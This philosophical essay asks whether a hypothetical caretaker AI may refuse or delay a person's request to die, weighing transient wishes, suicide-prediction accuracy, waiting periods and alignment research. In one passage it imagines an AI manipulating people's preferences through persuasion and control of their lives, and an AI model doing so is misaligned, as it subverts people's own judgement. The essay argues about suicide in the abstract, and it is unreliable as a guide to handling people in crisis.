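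In *Utilitarizam, unutarnja perspektiva i pitanje samoubojstva* ("Utilitarianism, the internal perspective and the question of suicide"), the Croatian philosopher Elvio Baccarini describes how depression interferes with that comparison. According to Baccarini, Brandt would have the person predict the possible futures in which they live and compare the best of them with the future in which they die. A depressed person sees fewer of these futures and is especially likely to miss the best ones. They also misjudge how likely the futures are, as when someone disappointed in love dismisses the possibility of being happy with anyone else. Pleasant prospects, such as travel or an evening with friends, stop motivating them.

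The loss of motivation is the hardest of these to detect from outside. A depressed man may agree that he would probably enjoy a holiday in June, yet feel no desire to go. Someone checking his beliefs would find nothing false.

Brandt also thought people sometimes have to rearrange their aims. His example is a successful manager whose business fails and who loses his wife, money and friends. Brandt would have him think about what he might enjoy in other work, such as selling shoes, and about a new relationship and friends who wouldn't desert him. The manager can't see these as real options while he measures everything against his old life.

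On this account, the passing of the wish is evidence of what was wrong with it. Depression usually lifts, and a wish that came and went with it was probably a product of it. The person was mistaken by their own standards, because they would have chosen differently with a clear view of their future and all their desires. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* distinguishes interference that corrects someone by a standard within their own outlook, including their "true" or "ideal" self, from interference that relies on a wholly outside standard. Brandt's test uses the first kind of standard, and interference based on it is much easier to defend to the person concerned.

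Brandt held that others may intervene when a decision to die is clearly irrational, but also that they have an obligation to assist when it is rational. Someone who uses his account of depression to refuse one request must also accept the obligation to assist when another person's decision is rational.

### A person whose forecast is accurate

Doctors tell a hypothetical patient, who is not depressed, that she faces two years of severe pain, after which she will very probably recover and be content. She believes them and accurately imagines both the pain and the contentment. She asks for help to die because she doesn't want to go through the two years, and she knows that her wish would pass.

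None of the distortions Brandt lists applies to her. If she is mistaken, it must be because she gives too much weight to the pain and too little to the years after it, and it isn't obvious by whose standard. In *The Rationality of Suicide*, Kamm considers the possibility that people have a prerogative not to maximise the good in their own lives. One could deny this and insist that a rational person always chooses the longer life if it is better on balance, but we accept something like the prerogative when a woman turns down a job that she admits would make her life better. If the prerogative extends to dying, the patient could agree that the longer life would be better and still choose to die without making a mistake.

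The freedom to settle for less may not extend to giving up everything. The woman who turns down the job keeps every other good in her life, while the patient gives up all of them. The comparison also has to include more than pleasure and pain. *Matters of life and death*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that desires and projects can give someone a reason to go on living even when they find little satisfaction in life.

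Brandt's defenders can reasonably reply that such patients are rare. Brandt thought that many suicides that look rational, such as those that follow a loss of status or wealth, are shortsighted. Few people can forecast their feelings two years ahead, especially in a crisis. But this reply supports only the claim that passing wishes often rest on poor judgement, not that they must, and the evidence on how often they do is mixed. Depression was common among the cancer patients who seriously wanted to die, but many of them were not diagnosed with it.

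### "I'll be glad I did it"

People who stop a suicide often predict that the person will be glad to have been stopped. The philosopher Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when such a prediction is a good reason to act. She uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would otherwise have happened, rather than feeling happy.

In one of her examples, she is choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She knows that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she concludes that she should, which seems sensible. In another, a fourteen-year-old girl is wondering whether to have a baby. The girl knows that if she does, she will love the child and be glad she had it, so she concludes that she should. Her reasoning has the same form as in the first example, but its conclusion is bad.

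We can't answer the argument by calling the young mother's gladness unreasonable. She may accept that waiting would have been better and still reasonably not wish her child out of existence. Harman argues that the reasoning relies on a false principle, which she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you reasonably believe you will one day reasonably prefer something, and that you won't then be worse informed or a worse judge of value, you should prefer it now.

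A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer does change, since it depends partly on whom we love and what sort of people we have become. The mother has a reason at twenty that she didn't have at fourteen, when she had no child to love.

If Harman is right, a survivor can be entirely reasonable in being glad to be alive, and we still can't infer that she was wrong to want to die. But Harman doesn't reject predictions of gladness in general. She thinks they are typically good evidence that something else can defeat. Working on the paper will make things go better, and that one fact explains both why she should do it and why she will be glad. The evidence fails when the gladness has some other source, and her partial list has four:

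- The gladness is unreasonable, as when a drug makes someone happy with choices that are ruining them.
- It comes from misleading evidence.
- It comes from love for someone or attachment to them.
- It comes from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

### What a survivor's gladness is evidence of

Harman's cases are about parenthood, deafness and careers, and each item on her list applies a little differently to someone who has survived a suicide attempt.

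The simplest case is a drug that would make people content whatever their lives were like. Since the drug would cause their contentment, that contentment would not show whether their earlier wish to die was a mistake. A caretaker AI that could produce such contentment could make every refusal of a request to die look right afterwards.

It is less clear whether gladness that comes from attachment shows an earlier mistake. Suppose a woman survives an attempt and has a daughter five years later. She can't wish that she had died, because then her daughter would not exist. The girl who had a child instead of waiting was misled by her gladness, because waiting would have given her a better life, probably with another child to love. The survivor would have had no further life if she had died, and her daughter is one of the goods that would have counted in favor of the longer life in Brandt's comparison.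 Her gladness is evidence that she had overlooked something that mattered to her if she had always wanted children, but it is weaker evidence if she came to value parenthood only through being a parent.

The last item on the list could apply to every survivor. Nobody can identify with the person they would have been if they had died, since there would be no such person. But survival doesn't automatically make people glad to be alive. In the surveys, some of the Philadelphia patients wished they had died, and most of the Dutch patients whose requests doctors refused still wanted help to die. So when a survivor is glad, something in her life or state of mind usually explains it, and her gladness can tell us something about them.

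A survivor's reason for being glad to be alive is more informative about whether her wish to die was a mistake than the gladness itself. If she is glad because the pain turned out to be treatable, or because her family had cared about her all along, she had missed something that was already true or within reach when she wanted to die. If she is glad because she has become someone who wants different things, the earlier wish may have suited the person she was then. Interviewers who record only whether survivors are glad can't tell these cases apart.

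In a note, Harman discusses a simpler objection to relying on predicted gladness, which is that a future preference can't justify a choice if the person will have the preference only because of that choice. Somebody is glad to have been stopped only if others stopped them, so this rule would disqualify the prediction. Harman doubts that the rule captures everything wrong with bad reasoning of this kind. The rule is also less of a problem for suicide prevention than it seems. A paramedic who revives an unconscious man relies on his life being good for him, and his later thanks would be a sign that she was right, not her reason for reviving him.

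### Present and later wishes

The prediction that a wish will pass might still matter if a person's later wishes had authority over their present ones. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) discusses a well-known example from Thomas Nagel that seems to support this. Someone has a desire to eat a persimmon tomorrow, but the desire will be gone by then, leaving them with a fruit they don't want. Nagel thought this was clearly irrational, even though the desire is real while it lasts.

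A wish today to be dead next month looks similar if the person would want to live by then. But the 2002 paper defends the view that people have reason to do only what serves their current desires, and argues that this view can also explain prudence. Most of us want our later lives to go well, so we have reason now to consider what we will want. On that view, the later wish to live counts only as much as the person now cares about it, and someone deep in despair may hardly care at all.

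The persimmon case also differs from death because the eater is still there the next day, left with the unwanted fruit, while a person who has died has no unsatisfied wish. The later wish to live therefore counts only if we give weight to wishes the person would have had. Doing so is reasonable, and it is part of what we mean when we call an early death a loss. But then we must also count, in favor of dying, any lasting regret at being alive that the person would have had.

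Derek Parfit thought that future reasons have authority now, and he saw this as a serious difficulty for subjectivism, the view that a person's reasons come from their desires. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, replies that Parfit is only partly right, though future reasons sometimes have this authority. This leaves open which later wishes have authority, and two cases suggest that a wish does not get its authority from coming later.

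A man in the early stages of dementia doesn't want to live on after he has lost his memory. Three years later he remembers nothing of this, enjoys his meals and wants to live. His wish to die has passed, but few people would say that he has discovered his mistake, because he now understands much less than he did. By contrast, a woman who wanted to die during a severe depression and wants to live after it lifts can now see prospects that she couldn't see while she was ill. In each case we trust the wish that the person formed when they understood their situation better. This fits the condition in Harman's principle that the later self must not be worse informed or a worse judge, although the young mother's case shows that meeting the condition isn't enough.

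Even a later self who is well placed to judge an earlier choice may be biased about suffering. Parfit imagined waking up on Sunday not knowing whether you had a very painful operation yesterday or will have a less painful one today. Most people would hope they had already had the more painful one, although on Thursday, before either operation, they would have chosen the milder one. We care less about pain once it is over, and Harman argues that this need not be irrational.

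The same preference affects how survivors look back. If the invented patient's two years of pain count as minus 10 and the rest of her life as plus 6, the total beforehand is minus 4. After the two years, she will probably be glad to be alive, because everything ahead of her is good. Her gladness is reasonable, but she is no longer weighing most of what she was afraid of. This bias matters most when the suffering is long and the life after it is short. For most people in a suicidal crisis, the worst of it lasts hours or weeks and decades of life may follow, so the total would be very different.

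### The reports that nobody can make

The record of what people think afterwards is one-sided, because only those who were kept alive can say whether they are glad or sorry.

| | The wish would have passed | The wish would have lasted |
|---|---|---|
| **Others stopped the person** | The person can say they are glad | The person can say they are sorry |
| **The person died** | Nobody hears that the death was a mistake | Nobody hears that it was not |

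People whose requests to die are granted can't tell us later whether they would have changed their minds, and this distorts the evidence in more than one way. Imagine 100 people who ask to die, 60 of whom would later be glad to be alive and 40 of whom would not. If a doctor refuses them all, she will hear 60 thanks and 40 complaints. If she grants all the requests, she will hear nothing, although 60 of the people would later have been glad to be alive. Judging doctors by complaints would therefore make granting requests look safer, while judging them by thanks would make refusing look safer.

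The record probably overstates how often the wish to die is a mistake, because people with a lasting wish may be the most likely to have died before anyone could ask them. The earlier estimate for the Philadelphia patients suggests that this bias was slight there.

The asymmetry favours waiting, but for a different reason, because waiting can show whether the wish will last. If someone asks again after a month, we learn that the wish has lasted that long, which we could never have found out if we had granted the first request. This strengthens the usual argument for erring on the side of life, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls the "no regrets" approach, and it is a reason to accept some burden on people whose wish will last.

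Suppose that a woman who asks to die would have 30 good years, or 360 months, if her wish lapsed, and that there is a 5% chance of its lapsing during a month's delay. On average, the delay would gain her 18 months of good life (5% of 360) and add about one month of unwanted suffering. If only half of the wishes that lapse were mistakes, the average gain would still be 9 months. So the case for a short wait requires only a fair chance that a change of mind shows an earlier mistake.

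The same arithmetic limits how long waiting is justified. As people whose wishes lapse drop out, the chance that a remaining wish will lapse in the next month falls. Once it is 0.2%, waiting another month gains about 0.7 months of life on average but adds a month of suffering. For someone with a year left to live, even the first month of waiting, when the chance is 5%, gains only 0.6 months. If a month of suffering is much worse than a good month is good, waiting stops being justified sooner. The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them.

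This also explains why the argument doesn't require us to wait forever. The dead will never be able to tell us whether they would have changed their minds, but we learn less and less by waiting. A more serious objection is that waiting is irreversible too, because nobody can undo a month of pain. That is true, so those who impose the wait owe the person relief in the meantime.

### How voluntary a choice has to be

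Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, gave the most developed account of when others may interfere with a choice that harms only the chooser. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he asked which kinds of conduct the state may make criminal, so his theory has to be extended somewhat to cover a doctor or an AI that turns down a request. He rejected legal paternalism, which he defined as the doctrine that preventing harm to the person acting is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition. He thought that if a choice is voluntary enough, the harm it does to the chooser is never a good reason to forbid it. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* calls his opposition soft rather than hard because it still allows soft paternalism.

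Voluntariness comes in degrees. Threats, false beliefs, drink, illness and haste can all reduce it, and few choices are entirely free of them. Feinberg therefore held that the greater the harm a choice risks, and the harder that harm is to reverse, the more voluntary the choice has to be before others must let it stand. A man who has had three glasses of wine is free to buy a coat he may regret, but a lawyer should not let him sign away his house until morning. Since death is the most serious and least reversible outcome, a request to die has to meet the highest standard.

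In this theory, a later change of mind matters only as evidence about the earlier choice. If people marry voluntarily and divorce ten years later, the divorce doesn't make the wedding any less voluntary. But if a man's wish to die disappears as his fever comes down, the fever probably caused it.

Someone who asks to die because she is sure she will always feel this way may be wrong, and a choice based on a false belief is less voluntary. But telling her what happened to other people like her can correct that belief. If she understands the evidence, thinks it over and still asks to die, the fact that many wishes pass no longer shows a defect in her choice.

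A sliding standard can be set so high that no one can meet it. Nearly everyone who asks to die is in pain, frightened or tired. If any of these is enough to make the choice involuntary, almost no request can succeed, and soft paternalism becomes hard paternalism in effect. Feinberg's defenders can answer by setting the standard in advance and applying it to other irreversible choices. Hospitals accept a competent patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even when she is frightened and in pain. A standard that accepted all such refusals but rejected every request to die would rest on something other than voluntariness.

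### Szasz's objection

Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who spent much of his life campaigning against involuntary treatment, thought suicide prevention was an abuse of power. He made this case in a journal article, *The case against suicide prevention* (1986), and in many columns, one of which calls suicide prevention "preventive detention, par excellence". Szasz argued that since we regard it as wrong to lock someone up because he might commit a crime, it must be worse to lock him up because he might do something that isn't a crime.

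He also denied that suicide is a medical problem. In a column on the website of the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), he noted that attempted suicide was still a felony in six American states in 1963. He argued that authority over suicide had passed from priests to doctors without anyone showing that doctors had a better claim to it, and he expected that people would eventually take that authority for themselves.

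This is a serious challenge to Feinberg, because someone has to decide whether a choice is voluntary. If a psychiatrist treats the wish to die as a sign of illness, and the illness as proof that the wish isn't voluntary, no patient's wish to die can ever count as voluntary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on suicide describes a related complaint that psychiatry defines some disorders partly by suicidal behaviour, so the link between suicide and illness reflects a judgement about suicide as much as a discovery.

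The soft paternalist can avoid circular reasoning by requiring evidence of impairment that doesn't depend on the wish to die. An assessor can ask a man what he thinks will happen to his brother's business, or whether he can picture enjoying anything next summer. If he is hopeless about matters unrelated to his own death, that is a sign of the distortions Brandt described. If his judgement is sound on everything else, the assessor has much less evidence of impairment.

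The evidence on treatment also gives Szasz some support. In his post for the Blog of the APA, Cholbi cites a meta-analysis of over 1,100 randomised trials in which the most common treatments for suicidal people, including medication and popular forms of talking therapy, did not significantly reduce suicide attempts or deaths. Deaths are rare in any one trial, so a real benefit is easy to miss, and a treatment can relieve depression without a measurable effect on suicide. Still, anyone who detains a person to restore their judgement needs a good reason to expect that doing so will work.

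Szasz's position is weakest when a person's choice plainly isn't their own. Someone delirious with an infection may try to end their life and, an hour after the right drug, be horrified at the thought. A rule against all interference would leave them to die before they could recover and object. Szasz's defenders might say that others can still talk to them, stay with them and offer help, but that may not be enough for someone who is delirious.

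His objection is stronger against detention than against delay. A right not to be interfered with doesn't oblige anyone to help, so a doctor who asks a patient to come back in a month hasn't violated that right, as long as the patient is free to leave and to ask someone else.

Szasz complained that psychiatrists refuse to bind themselves by contract with patients and claim the power to impose services that patients don't want. A contract might satisfy both him and Feinberg in some cases. A woman with recurring crises could agree on a good day that during a crisis her doctors may hold her for up to three days, and no longer. Her consent would be voluntary, and the limit would bind the doctors as well as her. But on the second day, she might say that she has changed her mind and wants to leave. If the doctors keep her, they are putting her earlier wish ahead of her present one. They can defend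 this only by showing that she had the better view of her life when she signed.

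## What an AI with far better information could justify

A caretaker AI that overrode a wish to die would be claiming to know better than the person does at that moment, as doctors do when they hold a patient to an earlier agreement. It would need far better information than anyone has now, because researchers still predict suicidal behaviour poorly, and their models are not designed to predict whether a wish to die will last.

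### What present models predict

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of attempts to predict who would become suicidal. Prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved in that time. In their summary, Franklin and Ribeiro wrote that a random guess would be right about 50% of the time, and that no known risk factor does much better than 60%. They were more hopeful about machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in large sets of records, and cited a study that had reached about 90% accuracy.

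So far machine learning has mostly failed to improve predictions of suicide. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and found that the algorithms did no better than older risk questionnaires. In studies that followed groups of patients, the algorithms classed 45% of the people who later died by suicide as high risk and 95% of the others as low risk.

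Even with those percentages, most of the people an algorithm flags will be false alarms, because suicide is rare. Suppose it screens 100,000 patients, 0.7% of whom will die by suicide within a year, the rate Spittal and colleagues used. It flags 315 of the 700 who will die and misses the other 385. It also flags 5% of the 99,300 who won't, which is 4,965 people. Only 6% of the 5,280 people it flags die by suicide within the year.

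Other studies have found the same pattern. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models tested on more than 14 million people. Most classified people well overall, but typically no more than 1% of the people a model flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* used a transformer, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. The 5% of patients it ranked at highest risk included 45% of those who died by suicide within 180 days, but only 1.6% of that top 5% died by suicide in that time.

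The 90% figure that encouraged Franklin and Ribeiro came from an unusual sample. According to Spittal and colleagues, 63% of the people in it had attempted suicide, so about 80% of the model's alarms were correct. If the same model screened a group of patients in which 2.1% harm themselves in a year, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, are more hopeful. They found 167 models, only 14 of which had been tested on new sets of patients, and judged that five performed well. They also cite the argument that clinicians now rely on subjective judgement alone, which a good model could make more consistent. That is a fair reason to use the better models to help clinicians, but it doesn't make the alarms accurate enough to override anyone.

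More detailed records may not help much. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared simple and elaborate models of suicide attempts after mental health visits. The simplest model ranked someone who attempted suicide as higher risk than someone who didn't about 85% of the time, and the most elaborate did so about 86% of the time. What people say about themselves may be more useful than adding detail to their records. In *Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment*, models that combined health records with survey answers could identify 55% of the people who attempted suicide within six months, and about 45% of the people they flagged made an attempt. But attempts were common among the people studied, and 45% was only about twice the overall rate.

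All these models share a more basic limitation for judging a request to die. They don't predict whether a wish the person already has will last. Both 2025 reviews covered models that predict attempts and deaths, and left out those that predict only suicidal thoughts. Franklin's team included suicidal thoughts, but it looked at predicting whether someone will have them.

Suppose a model for identifying lasting wishes to die were as accurate as the suicide algorithms, and 100 of every 1,000 people who ask to die had a lasting wish. The model would correctly identify 45 of those 100 and wrongly label 45 of the other 900 as having a lasting wish, so half of the people it labeled that way would be mislabeled. In suicide prevention, a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary phone call, but here it could lead to the death of someone who would have changed their mind.

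### When the base rate stops mattering

The same model would do much better among people who have repeated their request to doctors for years. If 900 of 1,000 such people had a lasting wish, the model would label 405 of them correctly and only 5 of the other 100 wrongly. When the evidence about an individual is weak, a verdict depends heavily on the group the person comes from.

Stronger evidence reduces that dependence. A doctor examining a sore wrist starts from the share of sore wrists that turn out to be broken, but that share hardly matters after a clear X-ray. The table shows the same effect for a wish to die. Evidence has a strength of 10 if it is ten times as common among people whose wish will last as among people whose wish will pass.

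| Strength of the evidence that the wish will last | Chance that it will last, if 10% of the group's wishes do | Chance that it will last, if 50% of the group's wishes do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 53% | 91% |
| 100 | 92% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | 99.9% |

The suicide algorithms have a strength of about 9 (45% divided by 5%), so the group still greatly affects their results, but it would have almost no effect at a strength of 1,000.

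The argument from changed minds doesn't suit a very well informed AI, mainly because it relies on a base rate. Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide, and that finding is useful when we know little about the person. An AI that knows a woman's illness, what treatment she has tried, how her wish has varied over ten years and what she says about it on her good days would learn little more from it. The LessWrong commenter accepted that exceptional information could justify an estimate far from the base rate, and a caretaker AI has such information by definition.

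Better knowledge will sometimes strengthen the case for refusing. A man may want to die because he thinks his debts will ruin his family, when the AI knows that the lender has written them off. The AI then has a reason specific to him to expect his wish to pass, whatever happens to other people's wishes. But the AI may also find that a wish will last. The 82-year-old whom two sets of doctors turned down might have said the same thing about an irreversible illness for three years, on good days and bad. The AI would then have to find another reason to call his wish a mistake, or admit that it is overriding a choice it has no grounds to think will change.

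All prediction relies on groups, since an AI can know that a tumour is untreatable only from other people's tumours. But evidence about those tumours helps the AI understand why this man wants to die. It can't learn that from the fact that most people who wish to die get over it.

Base rates are also still useful for checking the AI. Suppose it studies 1,000 people in sudden crises and concludes that 600 will go on wanting to die, when past records suggest that about 100 will. It may have discovered something new, but it is much more likely to have made a mistake.

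### Forecasts that the AI can make come true

However much the AI knows, its forecast of a person's later feelings depends partly on what it does to that person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues studied this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), using a mathematical model in which an AI can change what a person wants.

In one example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob hates the idea and would rate it at −100. If the AI shows him them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further exposure at +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them will show him the theories whenever the interaction is long enough, because the later ratings outweigh the first one.

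A caretaker AI trained to maximise people's later satisfaction could treat a request to die in the same way. After refusing, it might be able to make people content without a drug, through ordinary persuasion and control over their company, news and daily life.

But influence isn't always bad, since a good therapist also changes what a patient wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that the mathematics cannot distinguish good influence from bad, because the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence is welcome and one in which it isn't. The difference must come from facts about how the change happened. If a woman agreed beforehand to pain relief and regular visits, knows that these changed her outlook and still approves of them, her later gladness is good evidence. It is much weaker evidence if she would have been horrified by the methods.

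Going only by the person's original wishes doesn't solve the problem. In another of the paper's examples, a therapy chatbot serves only the wishes that a man called Charlie has at the start. If he begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot encourages them, even if he would later have questioned them. A caretaker AI built this way would act on every passing wish to die.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing wishes an AI should serve. Each either risked undesirable influence by the AI or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. When someone who depends on the AI's help asks to die, doing nothing has the same effect as refusing, so it isn't neutral.

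### Forecasts that the person cannot check

Suppose a caretaker AI tells a woman that there is a 97% chance she will be glad to be alive in two years. She can't check this, but she could ask for forecasts that come due sooner, such as how she will sleep on Thursday or whether a new treatment will ease her pain within a month. If these prove right, she has some reason to trust the AI, but they are much easier to get right than a forecast of how she will feel in two years.

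The AI's reasons would be more useful to her than its percentage. If it tells her that a treatable thyroid disorder is lowering her mood, another doctor can test for it, but she and the doctor can do little to check a claim that people with her exact history recover.

Independent auditors could check the AI's forecasts across many people. Among people it gave a 90% chance of changing their minds, about 90% should do so. Statisticians call a forecaster that passes this test well calibrated. Developers rarely run even this test on current models. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had assessed calibration for only 15 of the 167 models.

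An audit couldn't check the AI's judgment on requests it granted, so the AI could be badly wrong about those people for years without anyone finding out. People who expect a refusal may also hide their wish to die, which could distort the auditors' records as much as the AI's. The fairest test would be to have the AI record forecasts for everyone and check the forecasts for people whose requests it had delayed for a fixed time.

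### How long to wait

The right length of delay depends on how quickly passing wishes fade, and no study has measured this for everyone who wishes to die. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose 1,000 people ask to die, and the AI knows nothing else about them. For 100 of them, the wish will never lapse. Among the other 900, half of the remaining wishes lapse each month, so about 14 are left after six months. About 114 people then still want to die, and 100 of them have a lasting wish, so the chance that any one person's wish is lasting is about 88%.

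In general, if *L* is the share of wishes that are lasting at the start, *h* is the half-life of the others and *t* is the time since the request, the chance that a wish still held is lasting is *L* / (*L* + (1 − *L*) × 0.5^(*t*/*h*)). With 10% lasting at the start, this gives:

| Time since the request | Half-life of one month | Half-life of one year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 1 month | 18% | 11% |
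| 6 months | 88% | 14% |
| 1 year | 99.8% | 18% |
| 5 years | Almost 100% | 78% |

An AI would learn a lot from a six-month wait if suicidal wishes pass quickly, but almost nothing if they pass slowly. If it knows nothing else, it would learn little in either case from a one-month wait, the legal minimum for some requests in Belgium.

Real groups probably contain both kinds of passing wish. If 600 of the 900 passing wishes had a half-life of one month and 300 had a half-life of one year, 31% of the wishes still held after six months would be lasting. Nearly all the quick wishes would have gone by then, and most of those left would be slower wishes that would also pass. An AI that used a single average half-life could be much too confident after six months that a remaining wish would last.

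The model is less reliable when wishes return. If the AI restarts the waiting period each time a wish lapses, a man who wants to die every winter will never complete a one-year wait, no matter how many winters he has suffered. If it only checks that he asks again a year later, he will pass every time, like the man who confirmed his request on a second bad evening.

The AI can reduce the risk of acting on a passing wish by asking about it on random dates. Someone who wishes to die a quarter of the time will have the wish on all three of three random dates less than 2% of the time. But requiring the wish on all three dates would also exclude many people whose wish is largely steady, since someone who wishes to die 80% of the time would pass only about half the time. Random checks therefore can't replace a conversation on a calm day.

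Waiting is also a burden, and the amount of waiting per change of mind rises quickly. In the example with a one-month half-life, 1,000 people wait through the first month and 450 change their minds, which is about 2 months of combined waiting for each change of mind. In the sixth month, the figure is about 9 months. In the twelfth, about 100 people wait and on average only 0.2 change their minds, so it is around 38 years.

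If the person who changes their mind is 25 and gains 50 good years, even the twelfth month of waiting could be worth it on a simple count. But by then nearly everyone still waiting has a wish that will last, and they gain nothing from the wait.

Better information would let the AI reduce that burden. If it already puts the chance that the 82-year-old's wish will last at 90%, another month of waiting would raise this only to about 95%, even with the shorter half-life. A long wait would mostly prolong his suffering. Waiting would be far more useful for a 20-year-old in the first week of a crisis, about whom the AI is less sure.

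### Lives of ten thousand years

Someone who could live for thousands of years would have many more chances to act on a passing wish to die. Suppose a person has a 1% chance of dying this way in each century. Over an ordinary 80-year life, the risk is less than 1%. Over 10,000 years, only about 37% of people would survive (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), even if nothing else could kill them.

This gives an AI looking after very long-lived people a good reason for stronger safeguards. If the safeguards cut the risk to 0.1% a century, about 90% of people would still be alive after 10,000 years. The calculation assumes that everyone has the same risk in every century, but some people would have many crises and others none, and someone who had come through several might learn to recognise the next one. These differences would change the numbers, but small risks would still add up over such long lives.

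Long lives also make waiting a smaller sacrifice in one respect, since a year is a tiny part of 10,000 years. But a year of severe pain would hurt as much as it does now, and refusing a request to die could impose far more of it. Someone with a lasting wish to die might face thousands of years they don't want.

Almost any wish will pass at some point in 10,000 years, so calling a wish transient is useful only if we state a period within which it will end, and that period is short enough that we could reasonably ask the person to live through it.

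### What AI researchers have written

One brief search of AI preprints found none about requests to die, though some may exist. The closest was *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), which explores whether AI agents could help with advance care planning, in which people set out how they want to be treated if they lose the ability to decide. It notes that carers often struggle to find the resulting documents and apply them to the situation at hand, and that researchers increasingly recommend conversations between patients, relatives and clinicians. Requests to die are a different problem because the person asking can usually still answer questions.

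Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, have written more about the general question of overriding someone's present wishes for their later good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) discusses the proposal that an AI should serve the preferences a person would have if they were better informed. That works for the man who is wrong about his debts, but the paper points out that it leaves open how to help someone whose informed preferences change over time, as when a woman comes to value a life she had rejected despite understanding it correctly.

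London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give the clearest conditions for paternalism, drawing mostly on earlier work by the philosopher Alan Goldman. In their example, a woman knows that her friend wants to go uptown, sees him step onto a downtown train and pulls him off. Such an action is justified if:

- the helper knows what the person would choose if well informed, given their own values
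- the person doesn't know some fact that would change their choice
- there is no way to tell them in time
- the burden on the person doesn't outweigh what they would otherwise lose

A caretaker AI would rarely meet the third condition. When someone asks to die and waits for an answer, the AI usually has time to tell them whatever they don't know. The better it is at explaining, the less justification it has for deciding for them. The condition still holds when someone is delirious or too depressed to understand what they hear, and it justifies waiting until they can understand.

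London and Heidari don't want AI systems to be paternalistic in general, partly because a helper's estimate of another person's values is "likely not to be well-calibrated". They prefer limits people set for themselves, such as software that blocks emails when the user is drunk. The patient who agrees in advance that doctors may hold her for three days during a crisis is setting a similar limit for herself. Their model treats a person's values as fixed, though, so it doesn't cover wishes that pass because the person's values change.

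The most recent papers are more open to intervention but don't say when it is right. In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, several of whom work at leading AI companies, argue that AI should actively support human flourishing. They leave to future research the question of when an AI may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of that person's longer-term flourishing. They distinguish guidance that a person has authorised from goals that others define or enforce for them. A refusal that the person never agreed to lacks that authorisation.

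*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far an AI may shift people's preferences from how they would have developed without it. The paper concedes that this baseline isn't enough where the existing path is harmful, as in addiction, and that intervention may then be needed to preserve a person's ability to choose. This reasoning could extend to severe depression that is making someone want to die, provided that the wish itself doesn't count as the evidence of depression. The paper also argues that requirements should become stricter as an AI's influence grows, which would place an AI that decides whether people may die under some of the strictest.

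### Rating the five responses

The five responses open to a caretaker AI need different amounts of certainty, because a mistake does far more harm when the AI permanently refuses a request than when it asks a question.

| Response | Support from the evidence | What the AI needs to know first |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Strong | Nothing beyond the request |
| Offer help | Strong, though the effect on suicide is uncertain | What the person is willing to accept |
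| Delay | Good for a limited time | How quickly wishes like this one tend to pass |
| Refuse for now | Moderate in some cases, weak as a general rule | A specific reason to think this wish rests on a mistake |
| Refuse for good | None from evidence that wishes pass | No amount of such evidence would be enough |

Asking questions and offering help don't require a good prediction. Spittal and colleagues recommend that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm receive a needs assessment, treatment for any risks that can be changed, and effective aftercare, without first being sorted by risk. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an American analysis of how accurate a model must be to be worth acting on. It found that safety planning and phone calls were cost-effective even if only 0.8% of the people flagged would go on to attempt suicide. For a course of cognitive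 behavioural therapy, the threshold was 1.7%.

The case for asking also applies to today's chatbots, which can ask about immediate danger and help the person reach someone who can be with them.

Delay has good support, but its length should depend on what the AI knows about each person rather than being the same for everyone. A few days or weeks seems reasonable for a sudden crisis, and longer if the AI has reason to expect a slower change. For someone who is dying, the wait may have to be very short.

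The AI needs evidence about the individual to justify a temporary refusal. An untreated depression that is distorting all of someone's judgements could be enough, and so could a false belief that they can't yet recognise as false. If the depression lifts and the wish remains, the AI should need a new reason to keep refusing. Otherwise, it could renew a temporary refusal every few months and never have to defend a permanent one.

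Neither statistics about survivors nor a perfect forecast can justify permanently refusing a request to die. If the AI knew that a woman's wish to die would pass in eight months, it would have a reason to ask her to wait that long. If it knew that the wish would never pass, the argument from changed minds would not apply to her request.

Someone could still argue that an AI should never take part in ending a life, because killing is wrong or because the power would be too easy to abuse. These are serious arguments, but they don't depend on whether people change their minds, and they support declining to help rather than preventing a person from asking anyone else.
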